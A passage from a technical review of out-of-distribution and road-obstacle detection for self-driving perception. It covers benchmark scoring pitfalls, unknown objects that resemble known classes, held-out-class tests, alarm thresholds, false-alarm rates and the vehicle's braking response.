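RbA has the highest AP on the obstacle track but the seventh highest on LostAndFound-NoKnown, at 79.25%. Its FPR95 rises from 0.08% to 22.57%, so RbA must give some obstacle pixels in LostAndFound outlier scores as low as those of ordinary road. Its rank by mean F1, however, improves from fifth to second.

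LR is an even more extreme case, with the highest mean F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown, 72.60%, and an FPR95 of 100%. The obstacles it finds have clean outlines, but Shoeb and colleagues note that Segment Anything creates a mask only where it receives a prompt. Obstacles without a prompt may therefore get no useful score, which would explain why LR can detect the last few only by flagging everything.

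Older methods also rank differently on different datasets. Chan, Lis and colleagues tested ten of them on both the anomaly track and the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. Mahalanobis distance has the lowest FPR95 of the ten on the Fishyscapes images, at 8.7%, but its FPR95 on the anomaly track is 87.0%. Maximized Entropy has the lowest on the anomaly track, at 15.0%, and 37.7% on the Fishyscapes images. Like Embedding Density, Mahalanobis distance thus does poorly on streets unlike those in Cityscapes.

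A builder should choose a benchmark that resembles the intended roads and camera before comparing methods. If none does, consistently good results on several different benchmarks are better evidence than first place on one.

### Scoring rules that flatter detectors

Shoeb and colleagues criticise three features of the obstacle benchmarks.

The first is that scoring covers only the road, which removes most of the places where a false alarm could occur. In the imbalance example, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary pixels has a precision of 4% over the whole image. At the same false-positive rate, its precision would be 10% if scoring covered only the road in an obstacle-track image, where the road fills about 39% of the image. In LostAndFound, where the scored road fills 15% of the image, its precision would be 23%.

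A vehicle also has no hand-drawn outline of the road, so it needs another network to find the road. If that network leaves out the area around an obstacle, the detector's alarm there is ignored. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether it would be simpler to find the road and treat everything standing on it as an obstacle, without an OOD score.

The second problem is that SegmentMeIfYouCan, by default, discards small predicted regions before it computes component metrics. The cutoff is 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 50-pixel region could be an object about 18 cm across at a distance of 50 metres. The metrics therefore don't show how well a detector finds such objects or how often it produces small false alarms.

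Without the filter, Maximized Entropy's false regions on the obstacle track rise from 158 to 758, and its mean F1 falls from 54.2% to 30.3%. The filter also hides differences between methods. SynBoost and road inpainting, which fills in patches of road and compares them with the photograph, have nearly equal mean F1 with the filter (40.4% and 40.2%) but 19.2% and 9.3% without it.

Some real obstacles are smaller than the filter's size limit. If a detector marks an 18-pixel obstacle exactly, the filter deletes the region, and if it marks the obstacle as part of a 50-pixel region, the sIoU is at most 36%. Teams can avoid the filter by submitting their own finished masks.

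The third problem is how the threshold is chosen. For component metrics, the default threshold is the one that gives each method its best pixel-level F1 on the test labels. Chan, Lis and colleagues checked six methods and found that this threshold usually came close to the best possible mean F1, falling short by at most 4.1 points. The published score is therefore close to a best case, but engineers setting a threshold for a vehicle have no labels for the unknown objects it will meet. Shoeb and colleagues add that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, which neither AP nor mean F1 measures.

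Every image in the anomaly track and in Fishyscapes Lost & Found contains an unknown object, but a vehicle spends most of its time on roads without one. A builder also has to run the detector on long recordings of ordinary driving to learn how often it raises false alarms.

### Changed images for whole driving systems

The unified benchmark of weather changes and adversarial attacks was presented in April 2026 at AST, a conference on automated software testing. It tests whether a detector recognises whole images that could lead a driving system to a wrong decision. None of its changes adds an unfamiliar object to the road, so it does not test whether a detector can find one.

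The team ran nine detectors on simulated and real driving images and measured AUROC, AP, F1 at five thresholds, and running time. Density-based detectors performed slightly worse than distance-based ones. Results varied more from test to test for detectors based on reconstruction or on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images.

These results do not carry over to obstacle detection. On the obstacle track, image resynthesis has an AP of 37.2%, compared with 20.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 0.8% for Embedding Density. The AST benchmark is more relevant to a monitor that decides whether a vehicle should keep driving in the current conditions.

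### Leading scores

Different methods lead on different benchmarks. The table lists strong recent results in percent, some taken from comparisons by Shoeb and colleagues and by Yan and Elger.

| Benchmark | AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle track | 95.12 (RbA) | 0.05 (RbA with OoDDINO) | 89.9 (RbA with OoDDINO) |
| Anomaly track | 96.59 (LARAD) | 1.98 (UNO) | – |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 85.42 (Maximized Entropy, DINOv2) | 1.15 (Maximized Entropy, DINOv2) | 72.60 (LR) |
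| Road Anomaly | 94.13 (LARAD) | 3.96 (LARAD) | – |
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 95.20 (Mask2Anomaly) | 0.82 (Mask2Anomaly) | – |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 75.01 (Yan and Elger) | 2.52 (RPL) | – |

Shoeb and colleagues consider the current benchmarks saturated and call for new ones with video, several sensors and partly hidden or moving objects. Their claim of saturation is fair for pixel scores on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. But small objects remain difficult to detect when a benchmark scores the whole scene, as Fishyscapes Lost & Found does, and lidar scores on STU are much lower.

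High scores also don't show that a detector is safe to use. Chan, Lis and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety certificate, because a few hundred images cannot represent every object that might appear on a road.

### Checking a published result

These checks help a reader judge a reported score:

- Find out whether it comes from validation or test images. Plain softmax has an AP of 43.4% on the obstacle track's validation images and 15.7% on the test images.
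- Compare the test objects with the training outliers.
- Check which pixels count. A result for the road area says nothing about false alarms on trees, buildings or the sky.
- Work out the AP of random scores, and convert FPR95 into the number of false pixels per image.
- Look for mean F1 or another object-level measure beside AP, and check whether the scoring removed small regions.
- Ask who chose the threshold, and whether they used labels from the test set.
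- Check that the compared methods use similar networks. In the original SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison, the networks' mIoU on Cityscapes ranged from 79.9% to 90.3%, so some of the differences may come from the network instead of the OOD score.
- Look for accuracy on the known classes and running time on stated hardware. On the same graphics card, Chan, Lis and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per image for Maximized Entropy and 63.6 seconds for Mahalanobis distance.

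## Checking for unknown objects that resemble known ones

A detector that reliably flags boxes and tyres on a road may still miss a rickshaw, because it looks much like the vehicles in the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the detector's score can fully solve this problem. A network trained to tell known classes apart learns the features that separate them, and an unknown object may not differ from those classes in any of these features.

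This argument applies to both main families of score. Mahalanobis distance and similar scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features. Softmax confidence and entropy measure how sure the network is about which known label to give. Both kinds of score often change when an input comes from a different distribution, but neither measures the probability that it does.

### Overlapping features

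Suppose a network trained to separate cars from lorries learns only length, because that is enough to tell them apart. A market stall 4.5 metres long then gets the same feature value as a car of that length. The stall has no wheels, but the network has no feature for wheels, so no score computed from its features can flag the stall without also flagging those cars.

Li, Lu and colleagues produced the same effect in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

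Training on three classes does little to make a network learn a wide range of features, so the team also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the networks' features for both known and unknown images. Even with these examples of unknowns, which a real detector would not have, the probe could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes.

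Li, Lu and colleagues treat the probe's remaining error as the lowest that any feature-based method can reach. This limit is only approximate, because the probe is linear and uses only the last layer of features. A more flexible detector, or one that uses earlier layers as SAFE does, might have a lower error.

Features that could reveal an unknown object can also be obscured by hundreds that don't help. One experiment measured this effect by reducing the features to their main directions of variation and keeping the number of directions that worked best for each set of unknowns. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, keeping the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Engineers therefore can't choose the right features in advance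 without knowing what the unknown objects will be.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text and images. A classifier trained with examples of the unknown class separated it from the known classes with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. In one test, where the unknown class was newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the classifier reached 88% and the detectors scored between 51% and 60%.

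### Confident wrong labels

An unknown object can get a known label with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs "truck", with the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate those dogs from the trucks.

Large networks also mistake unknown images for known ones. One test covered 14 large networks and three sets of unknown images, with each threshold set to accept 95% of known images. Thresholds on softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknown images as known. Scores based on logits did little better than chance on pictures of striped patterns.

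The reverse error, flagging a familiar image as unknown, occurs when the image has no single correct label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which lowers the network's confidence. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

### Ensembles, outlier exposure and larger networks

An ensemble measures disagreement about which known label is right, so it has the same problem with unknown objects that resemble known ones. When Li, Lu and colleagues averaged over many plausible versions of a classifier's last layer, adding training images worsened detection until it was close to a single network's. Disagreement can still be useful when other scores perform worse, as with the lidar ensemble on STU.

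Outlier exposure gives a network information about unknown objects, but only about the kinds in its training set. A test of a related technique used a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Similarly, a driving network that learns "unknown" from furniture may recognise a fridge as unknown but not a rickshaw.

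Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure achieved near-perfect scores on small image benchmarks but performed poorly on larger ones. They attribute much of its earlier success to training outliers whose features overlapped with those of the test images. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on altered images by more than 10% in the CIFAR-10 test by Li, Lu and colleagues.

Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. With softmax confidence as the score, a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of the ImageNet-OOD images as known, compared with 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model. Even with that model's features, the linear probe had an AUROC below 95%.

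Larger training sets help partly because they include the "unknown" classes. Networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD is drawn, detected ImageNet-OOD images much better, although their accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. Training a vehicle's encoder on images of sheep is useful, but a test with sheep then overestimates how well the system would detect objects that were not in the encoder's training data.

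*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) compared four training losses and found the standard one, cross-entropy, to be the most reliable default, so switching to another loss is not an easy fix.

### No method led on every pair of datasets

Even before 2025, researchers had reason to doubt that any one score would work best everywhere. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared softmax confidence, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a new distance method on 16 pairs of known and unknown image datasets. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks were trained on all the data, but on only three when they were trained on a tenth of it.

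A one-dimensional example shows how either softmax confidence or a distance score can be the better detector, depending on the data. Suppose two known classes are centred on −2 and 2, and the difference between their logits is 2*x*. A typical known input at 2 gets a confidence of 98.2%. An unknown at 10 gets almost 100%, so softmax ranks it as more familiar, but a distance score detects it easily because it is far from the training data. An unknown at 0 gets 50%, so softmax flags it, but a nearest-neighbour score would miss it if there were a few stray training points near 0. Tajwar and colleagues built two-dimensional versions of both cases. Softmax had an AUROC of 0% in the first and 100% in the second, and the distance score had 100% and 32.5%.

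*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that OOD detection also depends on the training recipe. Across 56 versions of ResNet-50 and 21 detection methods, average OOD detection first improved and then declined as accuracy on the known classes rose. The effect varied by method, so anyone who retrains the perception network has to compare the methods again.

### Why road obstacles are a narrower target

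Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection may be too broad a problem and recommended looking for more specific ones. One candidate is road obstacle detection, which Shoeb and colleagues emphasise as a practical use. To avoid a mattress, a vehicle needs to find what is standing on the road, not everything that differs from its training data. A detector can do this by learning what road looks like, so the mattress only has to differ from asphalt. If the detector also flags an ordinary car in the lane, it has still found a real obstacle.

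The features can also come from a network that wasn't trained only on driving classes. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so its features aren't limited to those that separate cars from buses. PixOOD used DINOv2 features to achieve one of the best results on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track without training on outliers.

Proxy outliers also nearly doubled the AP of a DINOv2 segmentation network on the same track. PEBAL's results with a single COCO category showed that the proxies do not always have to resemble the test objects. PEBAL also lost far less accuracy in bad weather and at night than the CIFAR-10 classifier did on altered images.

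These results are strong evidence against the argument for boxes, tyres and lost cargo, but they do not refute it for objects that share most of their appearance with a known class. Many driving tests contain few such objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown as tests of small obstacles such as boxes and debris, whereas the anomaly track, Road Anomaly and Fishyscapes Static focus on objects such as animals and unusual vehicles. The unknowns that Yan and colleagues list for DriveOSS include boxes, chairs, ladders, backpacks and shopping carts, but no animals, unusual motor vehicles or people.

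### Unusual vehicles and distant animals

For the anomaly track, Chan, Lis and colleagues scored 59 images whose only unknown objects are animals separately from 23 whose only unknown objects are vehicles, such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages, so the two groups can be compared directly. The scores are percentages.

| Method | AP, animals | AP, vehicles | FPR95, animals | FPR95, vehicles | Mean F1, animals | Mean F1, vehicles |
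|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 25.2 | 30.2 | 75.6 | 71.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Embedding Density | 43.9 | 30.3 | 63.2 | 88.4 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 51.4 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| SynBoost | 54.7 | 57.8 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
| Maximized Entropy | 92.2 | 79.0 | 7.2 | 17.8 | 41.9 | 16.2 |

All four methods designed for street scenes have a lower mean F1 on vehicles than on animals, so they are worse at finding and outlining whole vehicles. The pixel scores are less consistent. Resynthesis and SynBoost have slightly better AP and FPR95 on vehicles, though AP also depends on how much of the image the unknown objects fill.

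Maximized Entropy, the best method in the table, has the largest drop in mean F1. Its training outliers may explain part of the drop, because excluding Cityscapes classes from them removed most road vehicles but left many animals, including cats. The size of the drop is uncertain because there are only 23 vehicle images, but its direction is consistent with the hamster and mouse result.

More recent networks also confuse unknown objects with similar known ones. Nayal and colleagues show their RbA detector missing distant animals that the network labels "pedestrian" and a toy car that it labels "car". They suggest that the animals' legs and the many pedestrians in Cityscapes contribute to the first error. The second label is arguably correct, but a toy car 40 cm long looks as large in the image as a four-metre car ten times farther away, so a system that estimates distance from known object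 sizes could brake far too late.

Montoya and colleagues likewise found that camera object detectors boxed unknown objects more often when the objects resembled known classes, but frequently gave them a known label. For lidar, the closest comparison is LiON's test with "other vehicle" as the unknown class.

The anomaly track cannot test for unfamiliar-looking pedestrians, because a person in an unusual costume still counts as known. An alarm on that person would lower a detector's score, even if the segmentation network had labelled the person "vegetation". Measuring both false alarms and wrong labels requires a separate set of such pedestrians.

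A separate model can check a detector's labels without being limited by the detector's features. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) gives SAM3 the class name the detector predicted. If SAM3 finds no matching object at that location, the method marks the box as OOD. It also marks boxes around nothing and known objects with the wrong label. But if the detector labels a rickshaw as a car, SAM3 may also match it to "car", and the method then misses the unknown object.

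### Holding out a similar class

A builder can measure the problem by removing a known class that resembles another, retraining the network and testing it on the removed class. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* has a list of similar pairs, which matches bus with truck and rider with person. The list reflects relevance to driving, such as similar behaviour in traffic, so the builder should check that the classes also look alike. For buses, the test could work as follows:

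1. Remove every image that contains a bus from the training and validation data, and take "bus" off the class list.
2. Remove buses from the proxy outliers.
3. Retrain the network, recompute any class means or reference vectors, and set the alarm threshold without using buses.
4. Run the network on images with buses, and record for each bus whether the detector raised an alarm and which label the network gave it.
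5. Repeat with other classes, including one that resembles no remaining class.

It is easy to forget to remove the held-out class from the outlier photographs. Engineers normally filter known classes out of these photographs, but once "bus" is off the class list, the filter no longer removes buses. The network would then train on buses as examples of "unknown", which would make the test too easy.

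Skipping the retraining can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unknown class, and got an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the same detector reached 91.1%.

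To build BDD-Anomaly, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every training and validation image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train, which left 6,280 training images. They tested on 810 images containing those classes. Scoring by maximum logit gave an AUROC of 92.6% but an AP of only 5.4%, compared with about 0.8% for random scores.

BDD-Anomaly tests similar classes less well than it appears to. Motorcycles and bicycles resemble each other, but both are unknown, so the class most similar to each is not among the known classes. Trains account for only 180 of about 14,700 unknown objects in the full dataset, so a detector could miss every train with little effect on the overall score. Chan, Lis and colleagues also found labelling mistakes in the dataset. A builder should remove one class at a time and report each result separately.

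Removing images can also remove examples of other classes. Most riders appear with a bicycle or motorcycle, so removing all images of these vehicles would leave the network with few examples of riders. The builder can check for such side effects by training a second network with the same number of randomly chosen images removed, then comparing the two networks on each known class.

The wrong labels a network gives to unknown objects matter as much as the objects its detector fails to flag. *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a network trained on Cityscapes without the bus class, which split a bus into segments with several different labels. The test therefore needs a rule for whole objects, such as counting a bus as flagged if at least half of its pixels score above the threshold, and recording the label that covers most of it.

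| Most common label on the bus | Buses | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 120 | 30 | 60 |
| Train | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Building | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Road | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Detector A misses 130 buses (65%) and detector B misses 110 (55%), but B misses all 40 buses labelled "building" or "road", while A misses only 20 of them. A vehicle would probably keep its distance from a bus labelled "truck", but it might drive into one labelled "road". For an object detector, the builder should also add a row for buses without a box.

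A linear probe can then help find the cause of the missed alarms. The builder trains it on the retrained network's features to separate buses from known objects, then tests it on different recordings. If the probe also fails, the features probably overlap, and a different encoder is more likely to help than a different score. If the probe succeeds where the detector fails, the features contain the information needed to separate buses from known objects, but the score doesn't use it well.

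If the probe is nearly perfect but the detector's AUROC is below 65%, the reason may instead be that some buses remained in the training data. Balachandran tested this warning sign on image classifiers, where it detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false warning in 32 clean tests.

A pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 complicates the check, because a builder cannot remove buses from the web images it was trained on. Comparing it with an encoder trained without buses would show how much that exposure affects the result. The retrained network also differs from the one in the vehicle, which was trained on buses and may have better features for large vehicles. The check therefore tests the method of building the detector, so a builder still has to test the final network on real unknowns such as rickshaws and carriages.

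## Setting the alarm threshold and the vehicle's response

A detector that ranks unknown objects well still needs a threshold, and the vehicle needs a rule for what to do when a score exceeds it. Engineers cannot tune the threshold on test labels, as is often done in benchmarks, and they usually have only a small set of real examples of unknown objects.

### Setting a threshold from ordinary driving

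Engineers can control false alarms using only recordings of ordinary driving. They run the detector on recordings not used in its training and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the scores exceed it. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes this procedure and gives VOS as an example, with a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution data. A vehicle needs a far stricter threshold, because if a camera records ten frames a second and 5% of ordinary frames exceed the threshold, the detector raises 1,800 false alarms an hour.

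Engineers cannot tell from ordinary recordings how many unknown objects the detector will miss. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that weighing misses against false alarms requires OOD examples. Engineers who have only a few real unknown objects can keep them for measuring misses instead of tuning the threshold, because a threshold tuned on twenty objects may not work for others.

A short recording can also make a threshold look stricter than it is. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) therefore chooses a more cautious threshold, which keeps the false-alarm rate below a target α with a chosen probability. In the simplest case, the threshold is the highest of *n* scores from ordinary frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that the true false-alarm rate still exceeds α is

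(1 − α)ⁿ

For a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, *n* must be about 3,000. For a target of one false alarm an hour at ten frames a second, *n* must be about 108,000 frames, or three hours of driving.

Three hours would not be enough in practice, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that new frames come from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones, so a threshold set in July may produce many more alarms in November. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) adds that this kind of calibration does not guarantee that the detector will catch OOD inputs.

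Adding stand-in threats to the calibration data might seem an obvious improvement. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested the idea on small image classifiers, with 24 monitors and nine threats per dataset, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. Each monitor had to reject the classifier's errors. One of their tuning rules picks the threshold with the highest g-mean:

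g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of errors caught, and specificity is the share of correct outputs accepted. Thresholds worked best when the calibration data included the threat the monitor would later face. Adding the other eight threats instead worked no better than using familiar images alone, where the classifier's ordinary mistakes served as the errors to catch. Dang and colleagues suggest that a varied pool of threats spreads out the scores of both correct and incorrect outputs, which moves the threshold away from its best position.

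The g-mean suits a photo classifier better than a car. A threshold with 80% recall and 90% specificity has a g-mean of 85%, while one with 50% recall and 99.9% specificity has a g-mean of 71%. At ten frames a second, the first would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour and the second 36. A builder would do better to set the tolerable number of false alarms first and then measure the remaining recall.

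### False alarms per hour

Ten frames a second is 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means 36 alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A common remedy is to act only when several consecutive frames raise an alarm. If frames were independent, three in a row would occur by chance at a rate of

36,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000036 per hour

That would be one false alarm in about 28,000 hours of driving if frames were independent. But a shadow, wet patch, fog or snow that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably trigger one in the next.

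Suppose 0.1% of frames still raise a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 36 false alarms an hour then form about 3.6 episodes, which last ten frames on average. Since 81% of episodes reach a third frame, about 2.9 episodes an hour pass the filter, roughly 80,000 times as many as if frames were independent. Engineers therefore have to run the filter on long recordings and count the episodes that pass, instead of multiplying per-frame rates.

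The filter also delays real alarms, because the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. A larger problem is that a detector may mark an obstacle in one frame and miss it in the next. If it has an 80% chance of detecting a mattress in each frame, independently of the others, it has only a 51% chance of detecting it in three consecutive frames. Requiring alarms in any three of five frames raises the chance of passing the filter to 94%, but the wait can be longer.

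### Consistency across video frames

Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, measured how steadily detectors mark obstacles in video. Their consistency score starts from the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip, and takes the share that the detector also marks in every frame. A detector could score 100% by marking the whole image, so they compute the same share for the background and combine the two:

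VC* = 2 × VC_obstacle × VC_background / (VC_obstacle + VC_background)

A detector that marks 40% of the obstacle pixels and leaves 99% of the background unmarked scores 57%, while one that marks everything scores zero.

The comparison covered four datasets. LostAndFound and SOS, both from Germany, and LidarSOD, from India, are fairly short. The fourth, AsRO, has 12 sequences from China that average about 1,200 frames each. The table shows VC* in percent.

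| Method | Uses several frames | LostAndFound | SOS | LidarSOD | AsRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 22.84 | 13.32 | 3.65 | – |
| Maximum logit | No | 52.11 | 60.21 | 37.53 | – |
| EAM | No | 49.33 | 43.75 | 37.81 | 1.62 |
| Mask2Former-Video | Yes | 35.06 | 43.13 | 20.37 | 1.85 |
| CC-SAM2 | Yes | 54.15 | 43.27 | 40.48 | 8.28 |

CC-SAM2, the team's own method, keeps SAM 2 (a version of Segment Anything for video) frozen and trains a new output stage on the known classes. On the long AsRO sequences it is far more consistent than the next best method, although its consistency is still very low, at 8.28%. On the short sequences, single-frame methods are competitive, and the maximum logit is clearly the best on SOS. On all three short datasets, switching from softmax to the maximum logit improved consistency more than switching from the maximum logit to any of the video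 methods.

Longer clips did not help either. When Rai and colleagues gave CC-SAM2 eight frames at a time instead of two, its AP on SOS fell from 65.29% to 16.92%. The frames were about a third of a second apart. A car at 50 km/h moves 4.6 metres in that time, so an obstacle can shift a long way in the image from one frame to the next. Rai and colleagues expect more frames to help at a higher frame rate.

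VC* does not replace a count of false alarms per hour. A false alarm on one small patch of road hardly changes the background term, even if it lasts for the whole clip and so passes any filter based on consecutive frames.

### Choosing a response

A false alarm can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the vehicle does next.

| Response | Benefit after a true alarm | Danger after a false alarm |
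|---|---|---|
| Log the data | Engineers can use it for retraining, but it gives no protection at the time | None on the road |
| Slow down | More time to react and a shorter stopping distance | Some risk from close traffic behind |
| Ask a remote operator | A person can judge an unfamiliar scene | The vehicle may wait in traffic, and needless calls delay urgent ones |
| Stop | Can prevent a collision if there is enough room | A collision from behind, or a blocked lane |

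Logging tolerates more false alarms than the other responses. A vehicle that raised 36 false alarms an hour and saved ten seconds of video for each would store six minutes of footage per hour of driving. Hodge and colleagues note that such data can lead to retraining both the perception network and the OOD detector, and to a revised safety argument.

Slowing down is useful when the detector's output is uncertain. Braking gently at 2 m/s² for one second takes a car from 50 to 43 km/h and shortens a subsequent emergency stop at 8 m/s² from 12 to 9 metres. If the alarm clears as the car gets closer, the car has lost little time.

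Remote operators can't respond in time to an obstacle two seconds ahead, so the vehicle has to slow or stop while it waits for an answer. The number of operators also limits how many alarms a fleet can raise. If 100 vehicles each raised 36 false alarms an hour and each call took 30 seconds, false alarms alone would keep 30 operators busy. At one false alarm per vehicle an hour, a single operator could handle them, though some calls would have to queue.

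Because of these differences, several thresholds work better than one. A vehicle could log at a low score, slow down at a higher one and brake hard only when a very high score persists and another sensor supports it. Each threshold has its own acceptable false-alarm rate. Engineers also have to measure recall separately for each response, because a detector that finds 90% of obstacles at the logging threshold may find only half at the braking threshold.

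### Designing the detector together with the brakes

*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) shows that an OOD detector also uses computing time that the perception network needs. The simulated car brakes if either an object detector finds an obstacle or an OOD detector raises an alarm. Both run in turn on one small embedded graphics processor, and a network that misses its deadline produces no output. A larger input image makes the object detector more accurate but also more likely to miss its deadline.

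They choose the image sizes, thresholds and type of OOD detector together, to minimise

risk = 3 × P(no braking for a hazard) + 1 × P(braking without a hazard)

The weights reflect severity, since a missed hazard can lead to a head-on collision, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. They imply a rule for a single decision. If the probability of a hazard is *p*, the expected loss is 3*p* for driving on and 1 − *p* for braking, so the car should brake when *p* exceeds one quarter. Applying that rule to an OOD score would require converting the score into a probability of a hazard, which depends on how common hazards are.

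The weights are open to dispute. According to *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023), such costs are hard to set because they often have different physical units. Needless braking is also more dangerous with a lorry close behind than on an empty road.

At four images a second, the best system without an OOD detector had a risk of 0.6337. Adding a detector and adjusting both networks cut the risk to 0.2104 with about the same processor use. To free processor time for the OOD detector, the optimiser reduced the object detector's input from 192 by 192 pixels to 160 by 160 and set the OOD detector's input to 64 by 64. Yuhas and Easwaran report a 42.3% reduction in risk, which is the absolute difference. Relative to the original risk, it is 67%.

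More time per image did not lower the risk further. The risk was 0.2735 at three images per second, and no combination met the limits at five.

Most of the remaining risk comes from needless braking. Needless braking has a weight of 1, so its probability must be more than half of 0.2104, or over 10% of images. At four images a second, that is more than 1,500 images an hour, a rate no passenger would accept. A car in dry weather would presumably brake less often, because the test used simulated rain as its only OOD condition and counted eight of the ten rain levels as OOD.

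Part of the problem is that every OOD alarm triggers the brakes. When the OOD detector correctly flags heavy rain on an empty road, the car brakes unnecessarily. Slowing down in rain and reserving hard braking for an obstacle in the lane would avoid many of these cases, but Yuhas and Easwaran did not test a graded response. They also treat successive images as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because rain persists from one image to the next.

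### Novel inputs or wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge a monitor by whether it catches the network's errors instead of whether it detects novel inputs. An OOD detector raises a needless alarm when the network handles a novel input well, as on an empty road in the rain, and it raises no alarm when the network fails on a familiar input.

To test how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and no others, on 27 OOD datasets with two networks. On datasets of new classes, every alarm was justified, but the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors because it missed all the mistakes on familiar images. It caught an even smaller share in the tests with altered images and adversarial attacks.

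The 93% depends heavily on how many unknowns the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 700 of 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. If it adds only ten, which is closer to the proportion on a road, the detector catches ten of 710, or 1.4%.

Real monitors also ranked differently under the two criteria. The monitor that caught the most errors did not stand out at OOD detection. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise cites recent studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did not detect errors well.

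The argument is a convincing warning against treating OOD detection as a complete safety monitor, but a weaker reason to drop it, because some errors are far more dangerous than others. Labelling a car "truck" and labelling an armchair "road" each count as one error, and the first kind is far more common. A monitor could catch hundreds of mislabelled vehicles, miss the armchair and still get a high score. Error counts also depend on labelled test data, which contain few of the objects nobody anticipated.

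An alarm can be useful even when the network happens to be right. Hodge and colleagues point out that a safety argument covers only the conditions it assumes. If the network labels the road correctly in its first sandstorm, engineers still have no evidence that it will do so in the next one.

A system can pursue both aims. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) treats difficult familiar inputs and novel inputs as separate reasons to withhold an answer, and lets the user set their relative importance. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* shows that the best score for this combined task is the expected error on known classes plus a weighted likelihood ratio between OOD and in-distribution data. Suppose the armchair has an expected error of 0.06, because the network is confident, and a ratio of 50, while a half-hidden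 car has an expected error of 0.60 and a ratio of 2. With a weight of 0.02, the armchair scores 1.06 and the car 0.64, so a threshold of 0.5 catches both. Neither the expected error nor the ratio alone would rank both inputs high.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which Guérin co-wrote, also presents the approaches as complementary. It divides monitoring into three tasks: checking that the system is within its intended operating conditions, detecting inputs unlike the training data within those conditions, and detecting signs that the model itself is failing. On a road, these tasks could detect, respectively, snow heavier than the vehicle is approved for, a mattress in the lane, and a pedestrian's label that keeps changing from frame to frame.

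### Smoke, roadworks and floods in 2026

Recalls of driverless cars in 2026 show what can happen when vehicles in service meet scenes they handle badly. The details come from the manufacturers' reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

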